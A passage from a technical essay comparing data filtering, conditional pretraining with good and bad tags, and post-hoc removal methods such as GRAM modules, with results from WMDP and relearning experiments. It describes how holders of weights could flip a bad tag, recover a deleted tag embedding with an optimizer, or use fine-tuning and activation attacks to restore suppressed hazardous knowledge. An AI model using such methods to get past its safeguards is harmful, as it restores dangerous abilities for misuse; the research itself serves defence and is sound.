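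The full two-stage filter used less than 1% of the training run's computing power. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cruder "strong filter", which skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more blocked terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" used only the blocklist in pretraining and both stages in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

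O'Brien and colleagues measured the result on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. Guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, called cloze, the options never appear together. The software instead checks which answer is the most likely continuation of the question according to the model.

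To see how much knowledge these scores imply, suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)/4$, which gives

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

The table applies this correction to the biology results and to Chen and colleagues' weapons-related questions, which also come from WMDP.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|
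| Biology, multiple choice | Unfiltered | 43.0% | 24% |
| | Weak filter | 34.0% | 12% |
| | Strong filter | 35.4% | 14% |
| Biology, cloze | Unfiltered | 36.3% | 15% |
| | Weak filter | 26.8% | 2% |
| | Strong filter | 24.4% | 0% |
| Anthropic's test | Unfiltered | 33.7% | 12% |
| | Filtered | 30.8% | 8% |

The filters removed about half of the measured knowledge on the multiple-choice test and nearly all of it on the cloze test. The cloze figure is probably more accurate, because a model can still rule out some multiple-choice options by general reasoning.

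A conditionally pretrained model trained on the same documents would presumably know about as much as the unfiltered model, so flipping it into its bad mode could hardly yield a score above 43% on the multiple-choice test. That is eight or nine percentage points better than the filtered models on factual questions. The gap might be wider for a larger model, because the unfiltered model here was itself weak at biology.

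### Teaching the filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP collection of 24,453 papers about the unwanted subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. It worked about as well as filtering while nobody tampered with the weights, but filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile training. Harmless training on Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

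The filtered models did worse against attacks in which an optimizer directly altered a model's internal activity. Multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but cloze scores didn't, so the attack may have improved the model's test-taking more than it recovered biology knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned a filtered model on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had rated most suspicious. This comes close to a comparison with tagging, because such documents would have carried the bad tag in a conditionally pretrained model. Training on 150 million tokens of them raised the scores less than training on the same amount of expert-selected papers. Restoring part of the removed text therefore doesn't quickly undo the filtering, though an attacker with all of it might do better.

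The hostile training used 300 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in pretraining. At the processing speed O'Brien and colleagues report for their pretraining runs, an attacker could repeat it in roughly nine hours on a single H100, a graphics card for data centers. They concede that 300 million tokens isn't very much, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands.

They expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Data on this subject is probably easier to get than that figure suggests, since the papers come from PubMed, a public index of medical research, but truly dangerous material may be harder to get because an attacker would need expertise to recognize it. An attacker using a bad tag would not need to do this work.

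### Removing single tokens

Dangerous facts can also appear in harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the neighboring subject of biology.

Their classifier labeled each token in context, so "virus" could count as medical in one sentence and as computing in another. They then compared two ways of using these labels. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal masks the loss too, and also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

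Their main measure is a loss of compute efficiency. Let $C$ be the computing power spent on training the filtered model, and let $C_0$ be the computing power with which an unfiltered model reaches the same accuracy in predicting medical text. The slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C}{C_0}$$

At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

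Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models medical exams, because a large slowdown in predicting text doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks medical knowledge. The filtered models scored close to chance on two of the exams. They did not do noticeably worse on unrelated subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. A judging model rated the token-filtered models' answers to everyday health questions about ten times less correct than the ordinary model's.

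They also fine-tuned the models on medical text until each predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. They compared against RMU, a method meant to make a finished model forget a subject by disrupting the model's internal representation of it.

| Method applied to the 1.8-billion-weight model | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
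| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

The advantage of document filtering is much smaller here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments differ in subject, baseline and measure, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but how thorough the filter is probably matters. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, their blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Rathi and Radford set their classifiers to balance missed documents against false positives, and medical remarks are common in documents about other topics.

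Neither experiment included a tagged model, but both show how quickly hostile training recovers knowledge that a model has learned and then only suppressed. An attacker with a working bad tag would not need that training.

### What filters miss

Not every filter works this well. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, measured from the 25% that guessing would give, so the model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. They found no significant loss on the harmless tests and could have filtered more aggressively, but the model would then have lost some ability in ordinary chemistry and biology.

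They also had trouble choosing a classifier. A large model given written instructions did best on synthetic test documents. But when they used it as a second check on the documents their main classifier had flagged, the trained model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. Tagging data with a poor classifier weakens the bad mode, whereas filtering with it leaves dangerous text in the data without the developer knowing.

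Somebody must teach a filtered model the missing material, but they can do so in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about biological threats. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no defense they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

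A filtered model with a search tool can fetch a page that was missing from its training data. This helps an attacker only if the information is available somewhere and the model can understand it. A conditionally pretrained model can read the same page, so its tag gives an attacker much less advantage when the prompt already contains the answer. The tag keeps its advantage when the knowledge is scattered over thousands of documents and no single page contains it.

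### Filtering and conditioning under intended use

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering on the same source data, and conditional training did at least as well on most measures. For the filtered model, they dropped documents whose sentences had an average reward below a threshold, then trained on the remaining documents repeatedly until the model had processed as many tokens as the other models.

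| Measure | Better method |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of the output | Conditional training |
| Personal data in the output | Conditional training |
| Python style errors in the output | Filtering |
| Similarity to GPT-3, on personal data and code | Conditional training |
| Solving programming problems | Filtering |

Similarity to GPT-3, a much stronger model at the time, was a rough measure of general ability. By this measure, filtering reduced ability more than any other method for personal data and code. But the filtered code model was the only one that matched the ordinarily trained model at solving programming problems when given a hundred attempts at each. The two measures give conflicting results for code, so it's hard to say which method reduced ability more.

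The ideal calculation predicted that the two models would be equally safe, but two differences in training can explain why they weren't. The tags applied to single sentences, while the filter kept or removed whole documents. A long, polite document with one abusive sentence could therefore pass the filter, and the model would learn from that sentence without a tag. The filtered model also trained on less varied text because it repeated the same documents. A filter that removed single sentences might have reduced both problems.

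In this comparison, conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust methods against hostile prompts. That is an argument for conditional training when a developer's users can only type text. But the conditionally trained model always ran under its good tag, so the comparison provides little evidence about misuse by someone who controls the tag. Someone who has downloaded the weights can switch that model to its bad tag, whereas the filtered model has no bad mode to switch to.

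### When only the safest text remains

Maini and colleagues trained one model on all of their web text and another only on text with a safety score of 0. After instruction tuning and the mathematics training, the unfiltered model fulfilled 38.8% of harmful requests and the filtered model 43.8%, which seems to contradict the case for filtering. They conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them.

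The explanation is plausible but not the only one. The text with a score of 0 also covers fewer subjects, which could make later safety training generalize less well. Instruction tuning included harmful requests for all of the models, so even the filtered model had some training in refusing them. The five-point difference is also small enough that repeating the experiment with a new random seed would be useful.

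More importantly, the test measures whether a model complies with a request, not whether it can answer competently. A model that wasn't trained on a subject can still comply with a request about it and write nonsense. A filtered model might therefore have a higher attack success rate and still be less useful to an attacker.

The result also doesn't show how filtering compares with tagging, because Maini and colleagues don't report a filtered model that also trained on the other safety texts used for the tagged model.

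Rathi and Radford found that filtering can even help with refusals. They trained their chat models to decline medical questions and answer all others. A model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it rarely refused other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

One proposed explanation is that the difference depends on the kind of material. A model without medical training can recognize a medical question by its unfamiliar words, so it only has to learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words in a hostile combination, so a model that has read little of it has no such cue. The models tested also had trouble telling one medical specialty from another, which fits this explanation.

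### Knowledge and willingness

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small part of its training data, but fails for propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to comply. A model can learn a propensity from almost any part of its training data and can act on it without knowing any particular fact.

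To test this, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on raw web text and one they describe as filtered. The second model's file name contains `metadata_5p`, however, so it may be one of the tagged variants. A judging model scored the answers to harmful requests, giving higher scores to more harmful help.

| Attack | Model trained on raw text | Model described as filtered |
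|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Prompt with examples of harmful answers | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning of a small add-on (LoRA) | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples brought both models to nearly the same level of harmful output. A filtered model may need to be taught to produce such output here too, but a little fine-tuning is enough. A prompt full of examples worked even better on the model with the safer training data, and it requires no access to the weights.

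The two models may not be directly comparable. The raw-text model's file name contains `gsm`, which suggests that it had already gone through the mathematics training known to weaken refusals. The other model's file name doesn't contain `gsm`. This difference could explain why only the raw-text model fulfilled harmful requests without an attack. If the second model does have a tag, the results also don't isolate the effect of filtering. They would then show that a tagged model, run without its tag or Safe Beam Search, has no lasting protection against hostile fine-tuning.

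These differences explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. They tested different abilities against people with different access.

| Study | What it measured | Who attacks | Tagged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, main experiments | Biological knowledge | Mostly a holder of the weights | None |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical knowledge | A holder of the weights | None |
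| Chen and colleagues (Anthropic) | Weapons-related knowledge | Nobody | None |
| Korbak and colleagues | Toxicity, personal data, code style | A user who types prompts | Good tag only |
| Maini and colleagues | Willingness to fulfil requests | A user, after harmless further training | Steered away from the tag |

Most of the evidence for filtering comes from tests for dangerous knowledge in a model and from attacks by people who can alter it. This is compatible with the evidence against filtering, which mainly concerns how readily a model produces harmful output for people who can only prompt it. A developer who fears that strangers will extract weapons knowledge from published weights therefore has good reason to filter. A developer who wants a polite chatbot behind a secure interface has less reason to, and may get a better chatbot by tagging.

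### The missing experiment

None of the studies cited here compares a flipped model with a filtered model trained on the same source data. That comparison would need at least three models of the same size, one ordinary, one conditionally pretrained and one filtered. A single classifier should label the data, so that the passages with the bad tag are exactly the ones removed from the filtered model's data.

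Removing the flagged text leaves the filtered model with fewer training tokens. Korbak and colleagues made up for this by repeating the remaining text, while Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool. Repetition might weaken the filtered model for reasons unrelated to safety, and replacements give it text that the tagged model isn't trained on. Training a filtered model each way would show whether the choice matters.

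Researchers could then generate text from the conditionally pretrained model under the good tag, with no tag and under the bad tag, and score each sample for both willingness and correctness. The filtered model would get increasing amounts of fine-tuning on the removed material. Let $A_{\text{flip}}$ be the rate of correct answers on the removed subject under the bad tag, and $A_{\text{filt}}(n)$ the filtered model's rate after $n$ tokens of fine-tuning. The advantage of the tag is then the number of tokens needed to catch up:

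$$n^{*} = \min\{\,n : A_{\text{filt}}(n) \ge A_{\text{flip}}\,\}$$

If $n^{*}$ were a few thousand tokens, filtering would be little more than an inconvenience. If it were hundreds of millions, the argument for filtering would hold for that subject. $n^{*}$ could also be zero, if the bad mode answers no better than the filtered model. Repeating the test with the relevant page in the prompt would show how much of the advantage remains when a model has a search tool.

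Medicine would be a safe subject for the knowledge part of the experiment, as it was for Rathi and Radford. They found their models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights too weak for question-answering tests, so it would need models of at least about that size. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues' 124-million-weight models would be enough. They published their code and datasets, and adding a run under the bad tag would mean changing one token in the generation step.

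## Can the undesirable part be removed before release?

If a developer could remove the undesirable mode from a conditionally pretrained model before release, people who download the weights couldn't switch to it by flipping the tag. There are four main proposals for doing this. The easiest is to delete the tag, which probably achieves the least. The best-tested is to give the undesirable material its own part of the model, but the developer has to plan for that before pretraining starts.

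### Deleting the tag

In the 2023 forum thread about the sentence-level design, a commenter suggested deleting the bad tag from the tokenizer and the model's parameters just before release. Anyone who wanted the bad mode would then have to rediscover the deleted entry.

That entry is very small. A model stores each item in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which enters the first layer whenever the token appears in the input. The toxicity models that Korbak and colleagues trained have 124 million weights and embeddings of 768 numbers, so deleting the tag removes this share of the model:

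$$\frac{768}{124{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0006\%$$

During pretraining, the layers above learned to respond to those 768 numbers with text of the undesirable class. The deletion leaves these layers unchanged.

Someone with the weights could use an optimizer to search for a replacement embedding while keeping the rest of the model fixed, the same kind of attack as the soft prompt used against Mancelle-3B. The replacement doesn't have to equal the original, as long as the model responds to it in the same way. The search requires some examples of bad text and the skill to run an optimizer, so deleting the original embedding would stop someone who can only insert token numbers. But a leaked copy of the original embedding would fit in a short message and undo the deletion at once.

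Deleting the bad tag is more useful against accidents. It works like a permanent block in whatever software people use, so the model can't generate the tag midway through a text and a programming error can't swap the two tags. The model can still infer the undesirable class from a hostile prompt.

In the warning-token design, deletion has a cost, because it would disable the protective Safe Beam Search along with the reversed one.

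None of the studies cited here deleted a tag from a conditionally pretrained model and then tried to recover the bad mode.

### Blocking the tag's direction

A member of the research team agreed with the suggestion and added that a developer could block the whole direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the bad tag's embedding. Between layers, the model's activity for each token is also a list of 768 numbers. Write $h$ for that list and $v$ for the tag's embedding, scaled to length 1. Blocking the direction subtracts whatever part of $h$ points along $v$:

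$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The developer can build this step into the weights, so it works in any software. Abliteration works in a similar way, and its mixed results suggest that the step sometimes disables a behavior, but not always.

Blocking should be harder to undo than deletion, because restoring the old embedding would have no effect. However, the layers may convert the tag's signal into activity along other directions. An optimizer could then search the remaining 767 dimensions for an input that produces the same response.

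Blocking the bad tag's direction could also damage the good mode. Both tags appear at the start of sentences, so their embeddings may be similar. If their cosine similarity were 0.8, blocking the bad tag's direction would leave the good tag's embedding with 60% of its length. Blocking only the difference between the two embeddings wouldn't help, because the model could no longer tell the tags apart.

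The forum reply reported no test of this idea, and none of the studies cited here tried it on a conditionally pretrained model.

### Distilling the good mode

Another reply, in the later discussion of criminality tags, suggested distilling the model into one that behaves as if the tag were permanently off. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. In this case, the teacher $\pi_T$ would run under its good tag with the bad tag blocked, and the student $\pi_\theta$ would start from random weights and train without tags. For a text $x$, training would minimize

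$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid \text{good}, x_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they agree.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that the random start matters a great deal. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean as the unwanted ability, and a second model on the English half alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students ended up matching their teacher's predictions almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that started as a copy of the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other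 took about as long as the English-only model.

A developer would therefore gain little lasting protection from training the conditionally pretrained model itself to act as if the good tag were always on. Even if its outputs looked perfect, the bad mode could still be easy to restore from its weights.

Lee and colleagues also tried teachers that had learned the unwanted ability and then gone through unlearning, which suppresses an ability in a finished model. Students with random starting weights relearned the ability much more slowly than these teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a filtered model. The method worked less well with a poor teacher. In an arithmetic version of the test, the weakest teacher solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and 62% of the wanted ones, while the best solved 1.3% and 80%.

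Distillation from scratch takes about as much computing power as another pretraining run. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues also started from a damaged copy of the teacher, made by shrinking its weights and adding noise. More damage made the result more robust but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the student matched the robustness of a filtered model with 60–80% of the computing power needed to train one. A developer who pretrains a tagged model for internal use and then distills it for release would use as much computing power as 1.6 to 1.8 pretraining runs, compared with two for training a tagged and a filtered model separately.

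None of these teachers was a conditionally pretrained model, and the difference could matter. After successful unlearning, a teacher predicts Korean badly even when the input is Korean. A good tag, however, mostly makes the model less likely to start a harmful text. If the student's training data contains a dangerous passage, the teacher may still predict the passage's technical terms well, and the student would learn them. The developer could reduce this problem by training the student only on text with the good tag, but the student would still copy the good mode's faults, such as its occasional toxic responses to hostile prompts.

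### How GRAM separates knowledge during pretraining

Each of these proposals must work with a model that has already mixed what it learned from good and bad text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead control from the start where the model stores what it learns. They developed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

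GRAM builds on a technique from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) that uses the kind of text to determine which weights training may change. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the region reserved for virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights, the model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text and needed a little more training to recover.

Most language models alternate between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. GRAM keeps a large MLP in each of these MLP layers as the core and adds several small ones, the auxiliary modules. Each module belongs to one restricted subject, such as virology. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are active:

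$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core, which is always active, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it's off. In a model with 800 million weights, the four modules were each a tenth as wide as the core MLP and had 49.2 million weights across all layers.

The labels on the training text determine which parts are active and which weights change. The table gives the rules for the 800-million-weight model.

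| Text in the batch | Active parts | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random module in 20% of batches | Those of all active parts |
| A restricted subject | The core and that subject's module | The module's in every batch, all other active weights in about half |

Before release, the developer deletes the modules for subjects outsiders shouldn't have access to. With four modules, one training run gives sixteen possible versions of the model, so a vetted laboratory could get one with virology while everyone else gets one without it.

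### Why the settings are a compromise

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.7 on a subject means that the model predicts text about that subject as well as an ordinary model of the same size did after 70% of its training. The ideal result is a high ratio on knowledge the developer wants to keep and a low ratio on knowledge they want to remove.

Randomly activating modules on general text prepares the core to work both with and without them. In a test on children's stories, a model trained without random activation had a ratio of 0.98 on general text when all modules were deleted, but only 0.87 with one switched on. With moderate random activation, both figures were about 0.93. When a random module was active in every general batch, the core came to depend on the modules, and deleting them reduced the ratio to 0.79.

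The second compromise is how often restricted text may change the general weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the method as freezing these weights during training on restricted text, but the main experiment froze them only about half the time. The stories show what happens when the weights are always frozen and when they never are.

| Restricted batches that change the core | General text | Topics kept | Topics deleted | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
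|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

If restricted text always changes the core, the whole model learns more from that text, but a little fine-tuning restores nearly everything the deletion removed. Conditional pretraining resembles this extreme because bad text can change all of the weights. A developer who wants a clean deletion has to give up some of what the model would learn from that text.

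### Comparison with filtering

The most detailed figures come from models with 26 million weights that Roland and colleagues trained on the stories. Four of the 48 topics had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with filtering, the unlearning method MaxEnt, and LoRA, which here means training a model on general text and then attaching a small removable add-on for each topic.

| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
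|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering on every measure, and it needed one training run instead of five. But a ratio of 0.77 is still far from zero. Children's stories share most of their vocabulary and structure, so even a model that never trained on stories about aliens can predict much of the text in one.

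The 800-million-weight models trained on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. GRAM and LoRA again performed about as well as filtering. LoRA has an advantage for a developer who only wants to publish a clean model, because the published part never trained on text labeled as restricted.

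GRAM did better than filtering and LoRA when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in an experiment with 400-million-weight models. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general, and both had a ratio of 0.85 on the restricted subjects. GRAM switched on all of its modules for unlabeled text and reached 0.60, but it did slightly worse on general text (0.96 compared with 0.99). GRAM probably did better on the restricted subjects because once a module has specialized in virology, it also picks up most of what the model learns from unlabeled virology text.

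This could be an advantage over tagging and filtering, since every classifier misses some harmful passages. But the missing labels in the experiment were presumably much more random than a classifier's mistakes. If a classifier always misses the same kind of passage, there will be no labeled examples of that kind to train the right module to absorb it. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

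### Attempts to relearn the deleted subject

To test whether the knowledge was gone, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the 800-million-weight models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted this well, while most of MaxEnt's effect disappeared. The token budget was nearly 600 times smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say it models a limited adversary, and they expect that more data or computing power would recover some of the knowledge.

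They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with a single training run for each method at the two largest sizes. Compared with an ordinary model of the same size, larger models fell further behind on the removed subjects and recovered less after fine-tuning. The second trend is partly due to the test's design, because the attacker's half a million tokens amounted to about 22% of a subject's training data for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. An attacker whose data grew with the model might do much better.

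The compute ratio can also hide an increase in danger. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though they lag further behind ordinary models of their own size.

A closely related method has passed a longer relearning test. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined its biology knowledge to a removable part. With that part deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to predict biology as well as an ordinary model. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million tokens, and a model that had gone through unlearning needed only 13 million. The method also slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6%. This is good evidence that deleting part of a model can protect about as well as filtering, at least in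 a small model.

### Why deleting a module differs from deleting a tag

A tag's embedding selects knowledge stored in the rest of the model, while a GRAM module contains much of the knowledge itself. Deleting one virology module removes 49.2 million weights, about 64,000 times as many as a tag's embedding contains. An attacker can't recover those weights by searching for a suitable input and has to train the model on virology again.

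The number of weights deleted doesn't prove much by itself, since a developer could delete 49 million weights that have nothing to do with virology. The relearning tests are better evidence, but nobody has run comparable tests on a model with a deleted tag.

GRAM only gives this protection if the module is missing from the published file. If a provider publishes all of the weights and sets a module to zero in the software, anyone can turn it back on, just as they could flip a tag. Someone who steals the provider's internal copy could do the same. If a version without the module is already public, they would only need to steal the module. Roland and colleagues also tried turning a module up gradually, by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. Performance on its subject rose smoothly to roughly that of an ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed the same. A provider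 could use this to give a customer partial access.

### What GRAM hasn't shown

Some dangerous abilities may depend on the same knowledge as useful ones. Vaccine research overlaps with biological weapons development, for example, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible in such cases. They also don't know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation, or whether the results would hold in models larger than 5 billion weights. Their tests measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't show whether it could answer a dangerous question correctly. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

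A commenter on the forum version of Roland and colleagues' post asked whether removal would still help once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that it would, because an attacker would have to put a huge amount of virology text in the prompt, and the provider of a closed model could notice this. If the weights are published, no provider is watching, so the extra effort would be the only obstacle left.

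GRAM's restricted subjects were also bodies of knowledge, whereas the undesirable classes in most experiments with conditional pretraining were tendencies such as toxicity. A developer could route every passage with a bad tag to a module, but the tests of GRAM didn't include any tendencies like these. Deleting such a module might remove some slurs and stock phrases but leave the model still able to be abusive, because the core learns the ordinary words in insults from general text.

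## When is conditional pretraining acceptable despite the risk?

Removing a module would probably not eliminate a model's tendency to insult or deceive, so a developer often has to choose between tagging insulting or deceptive text and not training on it. Tagging is acceptable if its benefits outweigh the harm a flip could do, which depends heavily on the model and the text.

### Four factors

- **Who holds the weights.** A provider can stop its users from flipping a tag but can't stop people who have downloaded the model.
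- **How severe the tagged class is.** An insult hurts one reader, while a working recipe for a weapon could kill many people.
- **How much the flip adds.** A flip matters less if an ordinary model would produce the same text after a few more attempts.
- **What filtering would lose.** Some undesirable text teaches a model things that its developer wants it to know.

A rough inequality shows how the factors interact. Let $V$ be the value of what filtering would lose, $q$ the chance that someone with bad intentions gets control of the tag, $n$ the number of extra harmful outputs they would then obtain, and $s$ the average harm from each. Tagging is better than filtering if

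$$V > q \cdot n \cdot s$$

Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but publishing the weights brings $q$ close to 1, so the right-hand side stays small only if $n$ or $s$ is small.

The value of $n$ depends on what else the person could use. If ordinary open models trained on the same text are available, the tag only saves the person some attempts. If every other developer has filtered that text out, a tagged model might be the only source, and $n$ has to include everything it provides. So a tag that is harmless today could become dangerous as other developers start filtering.

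The table applies the four factors to five cases. The verdicts are judgments, since few of the entries have been measured.

| Case | Who can flip the tag | Harm from a flip | What the flip adds | What filtering would lose | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, toxicity tag | The provider | Low | Little if the tag is broad | Recognition of abuse | Yes |
| Open model, toxicity tag | Anyone | Low per message | Little if the tag is broad | Recognition of abuse | Yes, with a broad tag |
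| Open model, tag on weapons-related text | Anyone | Very high | Possibly a lot | Some legitimate science | No |
| Tag on writing about misaligned AI | Depends on the release | Low in a chatbot, higher in an agent | Little for someone who can write a prompt | Knowledge of how AI can fail | As an experiment |
| Internal model for testing safeguards | A small team | Depends on the class | A lot, by design | The point of the model | Yes, if contained |

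### What a developer gives up by filtering

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic text classified toxic content more accurately and represented toxicity more separately from other features. These models also wrote more toxic text at first, but standard methods for reducing toxicity then worked better on them. Too much toxic text seemed to make the models harder to steer again, and Li and colleagues hadn't worked out the best amount.

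This is a good reason to keep some toxic text, particularly for a model that will moderate a forum or screen messages for harassment. It's a weaker reason to tag that text, since detoxification after pretraining doesn't need a tag.

Writing fiction and studying crime also require models that understand bad behavior. In the discussion of his proposal, Dearnaley acknowledged that people want models to write about criminals and evil geniuses, and that any model smart enough to do this can also simulate one. He took some comfort from the idea that fictional villains always make a fatal mistake, so a model that imitates them should be bad at long-term planning. This is not very reassuring, because even if a fraudster in a novel eventually gets caught, the letter that fooled his victim could still work on a real person.

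However, a novelist may not need the bad tag. If the labeling software can distinguish a story about fraud from an actual attempt at it, the model can write the story under its good tag. More accurate labels therefore leave fewer legitimate reasons to offer users the bad tag.

### Toxicity tags in closed and open models

Conditional pretraining with a toxicity tag is easy to justify for a closed model. Users can't flip the tag if the provider handles reserved tokens correctly, and a classifier can catch the offensive text that an accidental flip would produce. With the tag set to non-toxic, the model also produces less toxic text than it would after ordinary training.

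Filtering out harmful data may not be much safer than conditional pretraining. In an early forum version of *Synthetic persona pretraining*, Julian Minder and his coauthors removed about 5% of their corpus as harmful and found no clear improvement in resistance to jailbreaks. A commenter asked whether the differences between the models were noise and whether the filter had missed too much. The researchers added error bars, some of which overlapped, and conceded that their small classifier was far from perfect. They still argued that filtering out specific dangerous capabilities is clearly useful, while the benefit of filtering out general toxicity is much less certain.

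Anyone can flip the tag of an open model, so the risk depends on how harmful the bad mode is. The estimates for the toxicity experiment favor a broad tag, because flipping it would make the output barely more toxic than an ordinary model's. A broad tag's probability is useless as a warning, but people who download the model probably wouldn't monitor it anyway.

The developer of an open model should also expect later fine-tuning to weaken the good mode. Minder and his coauthors tested this in a later paper by training finished chat models on 60,000 harmless chemistry examples. On one test, the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original training brought the share back to about 2%. A developer could publish such examples with the weights, but people who fine-tune the model wouldn't have to use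 them.

The remaining danger is large-scale abuse, such as a harassment campaign. A broad toxicity tag adds little to that danger, because somebody planning a campaign could also fine-tune an ordinary open model. The developer should still measure the model's output under that tag before release, in case the tag adds more than expected.

### Weapons-related text in an open model

Tagging weapons-related text in an open model fails on three of the four factors. Anyone can flip the tag, the possible harm is extreme, and flipping it may give access to knowledge that a filtered model lacks. Relearning experiments suggest that filtering protects well against this kind of misuse, at least when the attacker has limited data.

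The fourth factor is the best argument for tagging. A vaccine researcher may need the same virology that a filter removes. Anthropic notes that filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants a second version for a vetted laboratory has to train it separately. This would be too expensive for the largest models. But a tag in an open model doesn't solve the problem, because it gives everyone the laboratory's version. The developer could instead host that version or use removable modules.

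Ordinary open models already contain weapons-related text, so one more model arguably makes little difference if it is no more capable than they are. This argument is much weaker for the most capable open model, because an attacker could get better answers from it than from anything else available.

No experiment has shown that flipping a weapons tag would make a model produce working instructions, and it might not work. But a developer can't take back a dangerous tag after publishing it, whereas they can train another model later if the filtering proves unnecessary.

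### Writing about misaligned AI

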